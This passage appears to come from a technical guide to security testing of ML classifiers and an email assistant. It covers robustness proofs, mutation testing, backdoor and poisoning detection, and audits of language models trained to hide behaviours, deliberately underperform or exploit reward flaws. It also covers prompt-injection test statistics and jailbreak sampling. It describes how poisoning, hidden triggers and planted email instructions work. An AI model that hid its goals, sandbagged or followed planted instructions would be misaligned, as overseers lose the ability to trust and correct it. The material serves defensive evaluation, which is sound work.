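ETSI suggests using robustness measures such as this one as stop criteria, with a goal that the tester sets in advance. It says that a network with a smaller constant could be considered more robust, but the company can easily lower the constant without making the network more robust. If it halves every class score, the constant in the example falls from 8 to 4, but the margin also falls from 2 to 1, so the certified radius stays at 0.18. A stop rule should therefore set a target for the radius and for the share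 of inputs that must reach it.

Once the Lipschitz constant is known, each certificate takes only one run of the network and a division. Lipschitz certificates also scale well when engineers design the network for them. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports a CIFAR10 network with 512 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 81.7 percent for straight-line changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. Making the network even larger improved accuracy on unaltered photographs but reduced certified accuracy. SortNet owes its lead at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 to the same approach, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art at that limit.

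### Why the CLEVER score is not a proof

The CLEVER score uses an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, where a Lipschitz certificate uses a guaranteed bound. A program samples points around an input, measures how steeply the margin changes at each, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope there. The score is the margin divided by that slope, so a margin of 2 and an estimated slope of 4 give a score of 0.5.

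ETSI describes the result as a lower boundary on the change needed to alter the classification. That would be correct if the slope used were truly the steepest. But suppose the slope reaches 40 in a region that fills one millionth of the area. A sample of 50,000 random points has only about a 5 percent chance of including a point there. If it includes none, the estimate rests on the gentler slopes elsewhere, and an attacker may be able to change the answer well within the distance of 0.5. A backdoor could create such a region.

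Dong and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the CLEVER score approximates a lower bound. Computing one score for a version of the image classifier GoogLeNet took them 12 hours on a graphics processor. CLEVER can still help compare networks or find inputs to test with a stronger attack. If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the score, the estimate was wrong. If no attack does, the input's robustness is still unproven, and the tester should not add it to the certified share.

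### What a proof leaves out

Even a correct proof applies only within its stated limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with a certified accuracy of 70.6 percent on CIFAR10 for changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line (ℓ2) distance. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 21.0 percent. These results are consistent because changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.74, some 12 times the proof's limit. A tester who reads "70.6 percent certified" without that limit could badly misjudge the network.

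A local proof also doesn't cover inputs that nobody checked. Certified accuracy on 10,000 old messages is only an estimate for future messages, and a poor one if attackers choose messages unlike the old ones. With a Lipschitz bound or smoothing, the gateway could calculate a certificate for each new message as it arrives. But that certificate would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, because the correct label is still unknown. If a backdoor makes the classifier call a phishing message genuine, it may do so with a large margin and a large certified radius.

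For text, the hardest part of a robustness proof is defining the limit on the attacker's changes. Suppose the tester allows each of 20 words in a phishing message to be replaced by any of four synonyms. This gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions, and bound propagation can in principle cover them all by giving each word a range of values. But the attacker can instead rewrite the sentence, add a paragraph or send the text as an image. A proof against those changes would need a formal definition of "a message that still deceives its reader", which nobody has.

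The sentence classifier in VNN-COMP 2026 shows how limited current proofs are. It has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. A separate program must turn each sentence into those numbers, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that program's mistakes. Two sentences with the same meaning may end up far apart, outside any region the verifier has checked.

The same problem is worse for the assistant. The company would like to prove that the assistant never acts on instructions hidden in an email, but a planted instruction can have the same wording as a genuine request. The company can move part of the requirement into the rule engine, where a logic solver can prove that no file leaves without an employee's approval. Attacks are still needed to test whether the assistant can mislead the employee into approving.

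## Planting known weaknesses to check the tests

If every attack on the gateway fails, either the gateway is secure or the tests are poor. A company can learn which by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the tests find. Mutation analysis of access rules already works this way. The method is especially useful for threats introduced during training, because testers rarely have a real backdoor to test against.

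### Counting planted and unplanted flaws

Suppose the company trains 20 extra copies of its phishing classifier, each with a backdoor that responds to a different secret phrase. It mixes them with clean copies so that a test team can't score well by flagging every copy, and it doesn't tell the team how many are backdoored. The team finds 15 of the 20, a detection rate of 75 percent. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate is wide, from about 51 to 91 percent.

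Error seeding uses this rate to estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose the same tests also find 6 flaws that nobody planted. If the tests find real and planted flaws at the same rate, the total number of real flaws T satisfies

6 / T = 15 / 20

so T is 8, and two flaws remain undiscovered. The interval for the detection rate puts T anywhere between about 7 and 12, even before allowing for chance in the number 6.

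The estimate is uninformative if the tests find no unplanted flaws, because it is then zero whatever the detection rate. A team that found only one of the 20 planted backdoors would get the same estimate as a team that found all 20 and nothing else. The company can then report only the detection rate, and has to estimate the number of remaining flaws with methods that don't need planted ones.

The calculation also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find. If the team is only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, it finds 37.5 percent of the real flaws, so its 6 discoveries imply 16 real flaws, of which 10 remain. An attacker's backdoors are likely to be harder to find than planted ones, because the company plants backdoors it knows how to make, while an attacker has a reason to choose one that the usual tests miss.

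One way to check the assumption is to put old flaws back. If outside researchers once reported ten weaknesses in the classifier, the company can restore them in test copies and see how many the team finds. Finding four would look much worse than 15 out of 20, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The old flaws are also a biased sample, because they include only flaws that somebody was able to find.

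### Mutating a neural network

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the method to neural networks, where a fault can go into the training data, the training program, or the trained network. For the phishing classifier, one mutant might be trained on mislabelled messages, another might lack a layer, and a third might have some weights altered after training.

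In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based their mutants on real mistakes. They derived 35 kinds of mutation from three earlier studies of faults in deep learning systems, which drew on programmers' forums, code repositories and interviews. Their tool implements 24 of them. Examples include wrong labels, missing data and an unsuitable learning rate. They excluded faults that crash the program, since almost any test would detect those.

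A fault in the data or the training program takes effect only when the network is retrained, and training is partly random. Two networks trained on the same data can give different answers to the same message, so a changed answer does not prove the test has detected the fault. Humbatova and colleagues therefore train the original and the mutant 20 times each and compare their accuracy on the test set. They count the mutant as detected if the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level and is at least half a standard deviation.

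Suppose the original classifier averages 97.0 percent accuracy and a mutant averages 96.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the runs of each. The difference is 0.75 standard deviations. With 20 runs of each, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, so the tests detect the mutant. With five runs of each, it would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time, and the tests would miss the mutant.

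The mutation score also has to account for the size of a fault. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the mutation deletes up to 99 percent of the training data. The training set itself can detect any deletion above 5 percent, while the test set detects only deletions above 25 percent. The score is

(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) ≈ 0.79

The training set serves as the reference because the network is most sensitive to the data it learned from.

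Altering a trained network avoids retraining, but the results still depend on chance. *MuFF* (2025) notes that the tool often randomly picks which layers or weights to change, and that the starting network is only one of many that the same training could have produced. Tambon (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, compares the results to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next, and proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. A company that reports a mutation score for a network should therefore state how many training runs the score is based on.

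### How closely mutants resemble real faults

In ordinary software, tests that detect mutants tend to detect real faults too, and a study at Google confirmed this for production systems. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, examined whether the same holds for neural networks. They took real faults from four public collections, mutated the corrected versions, and compared the inputs that revealed the faults with those that revealed the mutants.

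They used two measures. Coupling strength reflects how far the inputs that detect a mutant also detect the real fault, and behavioural similarity reflects how far the two sets of inputs overlap. Suppose ten messages detect a mutant, 40 detect a real fault, and eight messages do both. In simplified form, the coupling strength is 8/10, or 0.8, but the similarity is only 8/42, or about 0.19. Such a mutant is useful for choosing tests, though it represents a small part of the fault. (The study used probabilities in place of these counts, because of the randomness in training.)

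Mutants made before training were more realistic by both measures than mutants made from finished networks. *TensorMutation* (2026) describes this as an advantage of DeepCrime over DeepMutation++, an extension of the 2018 tool. But mutants made before training take much longer to produce. Testing one mutant of each of DeepCrime's 24 kinds, with 20 training runs per mutant and 20 for the original, takes 500 training runs. Ahmed and colleagues cite comparisons in which mutating finished networks was about 61 and 150 times faster.

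This evidence shows which mutants are better, but it doesn't show that a suite with a score of 79 percent will find 79 percent of real faults. The real faults in the study were also programmers' mistakes, and sabotage may look quite different. Comparing average accuracy will miss a backdoor unless the test set contains the secret phrase that triggers it.

For security, the company therefore needs mutants based on its threat model. To make one, it could add 50 phishing messages to the training data, all containing a secret phrase and labelled genuine. Testers who don't know the phrase then have to find out whether the classifier has a backdoor, which is much harder than noticing a fall in accuracy.

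### Searching for planted backdoors

TrojAI was a US programme that measured how well researchers could detect backdoors, or trojans, planted in trained AI models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020, and a NIST team ran much of the testing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 trained models, about half of them with a planted backdoor. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them without a network connection on models the teams had never seen, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand.

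Most of the detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has other clean and backdoored models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would force the model to give an attacker's chosen answer. It needs far more computation and relies on the trigger being small and consistent.

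Reese and colleagues score detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the rounds where trigger inversion performed acceptably, the scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.00. A team at Purdue University scored at least 0.90 in all 12 of its listed rounds.

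These are good results, but the share of models with backdoors will usually be different for a buyer. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of backdoored models and 10 percent of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90 percent of the flags are correct. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, about 8 percent of the flags are correct.

The perfect scores also depended on how strong the planted backdoors were. In a 2024 round on language models, every trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams scored 1.00. When researchers ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor is not always harder to find. Still, a company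 that plants only strong backdoors may badly overestimate how well its tests work.

A weak trigger is often enough for an attacker. If a secret phrase gets a phishing message past the classifier 20 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten messages has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through.

The way researchers planted a backdoor also affected how easily it could be detected. Another TrojAI experiment used simple classifiers to detect backdoor behaviour from a language model's internal values. Their best scores averaged 0.998 when the training examples had put the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere after it.

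Clean models complicate the count because they can learn accidental triggers, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, one clean image classifier performed markedly differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Flagging such a model is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find sabotage. But if an attacker can exploit the weakness, it should count as an unplanted flaw in error seeding.

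### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

A language model can have a hidden tendency without any trigger phrase, such as a bias towards one country's interests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 such behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess to them. A language model acting as auditor then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The table shows the percentage of audits that succeeded with six of the auditor's 13 sets of tools.

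| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words already fixed | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus changes to internal values meant to make the model honest | 22.3 |

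The three best tools used a helper model to write varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the auditor often failed to use them. Trying to make the models honest hindered the audit, because they admitted to misconduct that nobody had planted and the auditor followed these false leads.

The choice of planting method changed the results about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess it. They succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger kind. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

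A company that audits its assistant's model therefore cannot claim a 58 percent chance of finding a supplier's hidden behaviour, because it does not know which group the behaviour would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training tends to leave recognisable traces. The scoring is also lenient because it does not penalise the auditor for nine wrong guesses, each of which someone would have to investigate in a real audit.

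Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. In the other, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

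### Canaries in the training data

Planting can also measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant on employees' emails and worries that the assistant could reveal an account number from them. The company can use canaries, made-up records that are harmless if they leak. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes creating a large pool of random canaries, inserting some into the training data, training the model, and comparing the inserted canaries with those left out.

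The usual score is exposure, which *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) defines as

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of possible canaries and the rank is the inserted canary's position when the model sorts them all from most to least likely. With a million candidates, first place gives an exposure of 19.93, and 1,000th place gives 9.97. A canary that the model has never seen is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so it has an exposure of at least 3 about one time in eight by chance.

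The number of times a canary is inserted affects its exposure. In *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022), canaries inserted only once had exposures below 3, even in a model with no privacy protection. In the study of diffusion models, which generate images, some canaries reached the maximum possible exposure of 10 after two insertions. If a real account number appears in 40 emails, a canary that appears once is a poor substitute for it. The company should insert some canaries once, others five times and others 40 times.

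A high exposure proves that the model has memorised something it should not have. A low one proves only that the audit did not detect memorisation of these canaries. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends reporting a matching lower bound on ε, the parameter of a formal privacy guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee says that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a test correctly recognises 30 percent of inserted canaries and wrongly picks out 1 percent of those left out. The ratio is 30, so

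ε ≥ ln 30 ≈ 3.4

before allowing for sampling error. If the company had promised an ε of 2, the audit would refute the promise. But an audit that found a lower bound of 0.5 would not confirm it, because a better test might find more.

Recent work makes it harder to apply canary results to real records. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that the text around a canary's secret greatly affects how well the model memorises it. Adding more canaries could also dramatically increase memorisation, so the audit itself may add to the memorisation it measures. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) found that the degree of randomness that makes a canary most memorable rises with the capacity of the part of the model being fine-tuned. Using the same canaries for every model could therefore make a larger model look safer than it is.

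### Inspecting the training data

Testers can also look for poisoned records before training. A clean random sample is a poor criterion for accepting the data if an attacker needs to poison only a few records.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. In models of every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

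The largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

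Now suppose that a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that testers inspect a million at random. Each poisoned document has a 0.1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent

To raise the chance of finding a poisoned document to 95 percent, the testers would have to inspect about 12 million documents. If they recognise only half of the poisoned documents they inspect, the chance of finding one in the original million-document sample falls to about 12 percent. Even if there were 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the attack needed, that sample would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time.

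The share of a corpus that testers must inspect depends on the number of poisoned documents, not on the size of the corpus. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a random sample must cover about 1.2 percent of the corpus. In a set of 200,000 phishing examples, that is about 2,400 messages, which a small team can read. Testers must read more documents as the corpus grows, but an attacker does not need to plant more.

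The figure of 250 comes from narrow conditions. The main experiments used one simple attack, and a further test made a model switch from English to German. More complex behaviour, such as an assistant secretly forwarding files, may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that commercial models later receive. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. These experiments do not establish 250 as a safe limit or a universal requirement, especially for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

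The company can run every document through an automatic filter instead of relying on a random sample, and plant poisoned documents to measure how many the filter catches. If it removes 90 percent, about 25 of 250 poisoned documents remain, well below the 100 with which attacks failed in the experiments. An attacker would need to submit 2,500 to get 250 through. This assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but all the documents in one attack may share a feature that it overlooks, so it could miss them all. The planted documents should therefore represent several kinds of attack, and the company should report a separate catch rate for each.

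## How many failed attacks justify stopping

Planted weaknesses show how good the tests are, but not how often a real attack would succeed. Suppose the company hides instructions in 300 emails and the assistant follows none of them. Before stopping, the test team has to know how high the attack's success rate could still be and how many times an attacker can try.

### The rule of three

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that would leave only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

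(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent attacks all fail, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures the limit is 1 percent. The true rate may be zero, but it could plausibly be half a percent, since attacks with that success rate would fail 300 times in a row about 22 percent of the time. Halving the limit takes twice as many tests, and raising the confidence level to 99 percent replaces the 3 with 4.6. If the judge detects only 80 percent of successful attacks, the limit after 300 failures rises from 1 to 1.25 percent.

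### Starting from the attacker's tries

A success rate of 1 percent sounds low, but an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer and is asked a million questions a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

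A stop rule should therefore start with the number of tries k that the attacker is assumed to have, and with the largest acceptable chance R that at least one of them works. At the highest acceptable success rate, (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 − R. Combining this with the equation for a clean record eliminates p:

n = k × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − R)

The table gives the number of independent failed attempts that the rule requires, with no successes.

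| Attacker's tries | At most a 50% chance of a success | At most 10% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | 28,434 | 298,073 |

A program can run 2,844 attacks on the assistant and search its tool logs for a leaked file, but nobody can run that many tests of whether a false summary persuades an employee to pay the wrong account. The company therefore has to accept a weaker claim for that obligation.

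The number of tries, k, is the total for all attackers over the period the claim covers, so fifty attackers with 100 tries each make k 5,000. The company can reduce k by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, but an attacker can return from a new domain, so the plan should state how many such returns it allows for.

If an attack succeeds, the team has to fix the weakness and start counting again from zero. But if the fixes don't work, the team could still pass by chance after enough restarts. At a true success rate of 1 percent, a batch of 300 attempts has a 5 percent chance of containing no successful attacks, but the chance of getting at least one such batch in five is 22 percent. The company should therefore report every batch, including those in which an attack succeeded.

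A success rate of 1 percent can also describe two different assistants. In one, each hostile email has a 1 percent chance of working every time it is sent. In the other, one email in 100 works every time and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 randomly chosen emails has the same 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once against either assistant. But an attacker who finds an email that always works against the second assistant can reuse or sell it, and the assistant will fail every time it receives that email.

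### Tests that resemble each other

The 300 hostile emails are probably not independent tests. Suppose the team wrote 30 templates and made ten variants of each by changing names and wording. If the assistant ignores one variant, it is likely to ignore the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with a simple formula. For groups of m tests whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent tests is

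n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 emails are equivalent to about 55 independent ones (300 / 5.5). The upper limit on the success rate rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

This correction is cautious because it corresponds to roughly the least informative way outcomes can have that correlation. Under the beta-binomial model, a common description of grouped outcomes, the limit would be about 3.4 percent. But the company can't choose a model or estimate ρ from 300 failed attacks, because identical outcomes contain no information about correlation. It can take ρ from an earlier version of the assistant on which some attacks worked, or assume a high value. If ρ is 1, the 300 emails count as 30 and the limit is 10 percent.

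Writing more variants of each template barely helps. A thousand variants of each would make 30,000 tests, but at a correlation of 0.5 they count as only 60 independent tests. Three hundred unrelated templates with one variant each count as 300. Running the same email many times also adds little, although it does reveal rare answers to that email.

### Failure types that no test has shown

The rule of three applies only while no attack has succeeded, and early tests of an assistant usually find something. Suppose 500 attempts produce 60 successes, which the testers sort into 11 types, such as obeying text in an image or trusting a forged reply from a manager. Four of the types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt shows a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of attempts:

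f₁ / n = 4 / 500 = 0.8 percent

At that rate, a new type would turn up after about 125 more attempts on average.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, whose operators chose three-letter groups from a book. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates this work. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 40.1 percent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000. The method works because the groups seen once are the rarest known ones, and unseen groups are probably rarer still.

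*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software testing by treating each test input as an animal and each program behaviour as a species. The estimate is useful even if no test has failed, because a vulnerability that no test has triggered would count as a new species. The chance of finding any new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next test reveals a vulnerability.

For the assistant, a species could be a sequence of tool calls. If 1,000 failed attacks produced 25 sequences that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the bound is 2.5 percent. The rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.3 percent, so it is the better choice for limiting the probability of a failure that the oracle can recognise. Good–Turing is more useful as a warning that the assistant is still behaving in new ways, some of which may be failures that the oracle was not designed to detect.

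The estimate is also easy to manipulate. If the testers merge the four types seen once into two broader types, each broader type has occurred twice and the estimate falls to zero. They should therefore define the types before testing. The estimate also varies by chance: a count of four is compatible with an expected count from about 1 to 10, which would put the probability of a new type between roughly 0.2 and 2 percent.

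One test can also reveal several new types. An attack that makes the assistant search files, open one and forward it may add three types, although only one attempt did anything new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a single run that reaches a long, rarely used part of a program and raises the number of program parts seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives a Good–Turing estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

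The proposed remedy is to count the tests that contain something seen only once, rather than the things themselves. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs, this cut the median error to one-fifth. If the assistant's four rare types came from only two attempts, the estimate would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 percent.

### How guided search biases the estimate

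Both Good–Turing and the rule of three assume that every attempt comes from the same distribution. A guided search breaks this assumption because it builds on inputs that revealed something new, so its chance of finding a particular fault increases as it runs.

Suppose an attack program makes 450 attempts with plain text, then finds that the assistant reads instructions in scanned images and makes its last 50 attempts with scans. Three of the four types seen once come from those last 50 attempts. The estimate is 4 / 500, or 0.8 percent, over all the attempts, but 3 / 50, or 6 percent, over the last 50. The next attempt will also use a scan, so the 0.8 percent estimate is badly out of date.

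The rule of three has the same problem. If the chance of success rises steadily from zero over 300 attempts and all of them fail, the 1 percent limit applies to the average chance across those attempts, so the chance on the last attempt could be 2 percent.

Böhme's first experiments, on six programs with a guided fuzzer, found reasonably low bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk, and that reaching the permitted level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer than they suggest. The paper proposed new estimators that allow for the bias. A tester who lacks such an estimator can run the guided search first, then freeze the attack program and count only new attempts from the frozen version towards the limit.

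A stop rule can also use the rate of discovery directly. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This rule is a sensible way to save computing time, but a low discovery rate is weak evidence of security, because discovery may also slow down when the fuzzer gets stuck.

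### Rare failures of language models

A language model that picks its words partly by chance may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

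Errors by the automatic judge could account for some of this increase. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63 percent of requests at least once, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors affect their estimates, so the 74 percent is best read alongside a human check of the flagged answers.

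Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, recommended sampling about three answers per prompt as a practical compromise. They took one to five answers per prompt from several small models, used simple rules to label harmful ones, and counted a prompt as successful if any of its answers was harmful. More answers revealed more successes, but most of the gain came early.

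That recommendation is unsafe for rare failures. Three samples have a 3 percent chance of revealing an answer that occurs 1 percent of the time, and five samples have a 5 percent chance. A curve that stops at five can look flat because the common failures have already appeared and the rare ones have not. With three answers per prompt, the study also had few successes, 16 on one model and four on another. On the second model, the study's word-based detector could not reliably separate the few harmful answers from the rest, so a simple filter cannot replace judging the samples.

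Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They made this version by adding a vector, calculated from the difference between safe and unsafe examples, to the model's internal values. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

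Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10 percent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 percent of the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples the answer occurs about 50 times, and the estimate is

50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01 percent

Direct sampling would need about 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answer, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. The method also needs the model's weights, and it can miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version of the model rarely produces.

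### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures among far more queries than they tested. Their method starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester measures this for perhaps 1,000 queries, takes the ten highest values and extrapolates from them. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

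−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵇ

where the tester fits c and b to the ten values. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. Another tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a quarter again, to 2.25, and the next to about 1.69. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2 percent, although no tested query came near that level.

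Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

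Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75 percent of its predictions were correct. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test next, but their errors are too large to justify stopping when a forecast falls slightly below a company's permitted risk.

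Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But the tested and unseen queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, split at random into two groups. The result shows that the forecast works for new wordings of known requests, but is weaker evidence that it works for new kinds of request.

### The attacker chooses the attacks

The main objection to all these limits is that they hold only for the distribution of attacks that the testers sampled, and an attacker can choose another. Three hundred failed attacks in plain English put no limit on the success rate of attacks in scanned Japanese text. Li and colleagues similarly consider it meaningless to test ordinary accuracy apart from the context in which a network will operate. Unlike a hospital, which can sample images from its own patients, the company cannot sample the emails that attackers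 have yet to write. Jones and colleagues assume that tested and future queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

The objection has no complete answer, but testers can weaken it by using the strongest attacks available, after checking that those attacks work as intended. They should also calculate an upper limit on the success rate of each attack method separately, because an attacker who knows which method is best will use only that one. If 300 failures are spread evenly over ten methods, each method has failed only 30 times and could still succeed about 10 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 percent for each method takes 300 independent failures per method, or 3,000 in all.

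Fresh testers help because each brings a different distribution of attacks. The company can give several teams the same time and access, withhold earlier results, and treat each team as one trial. If ten teams all fail, the exact 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that a similar team would succeed is 26 percent (3/n is a poor approximation for so few trials). This is much higher than 1 percent, but it better reflects the chance that a new attacker would find a way in. It still assumes that attackers resemble the teams, whereas a criminal group may have more patience and more to gain.

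The company should also state the budget behind its claim, including the number of attempts, the working time, the computing cost and the attacker's access. If it reports that "no team of two succeeded in five days with 2,000 attempts and no access to the weights", readers can compare that budget with a realistic attacker's and see that the claim gives no assurance against someone with 50,000 attempts.

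### When a change makes the estimate void

A limit applies only to the system that the testers attacked. It becomes void if anyone changes the model version, the assistant's hidden instructions, its tools, the randomness of its answers or the filters around it. A supplier may replace a hosted model without telling its customers, so the company should fix the version in its contract or check for changes regularly.

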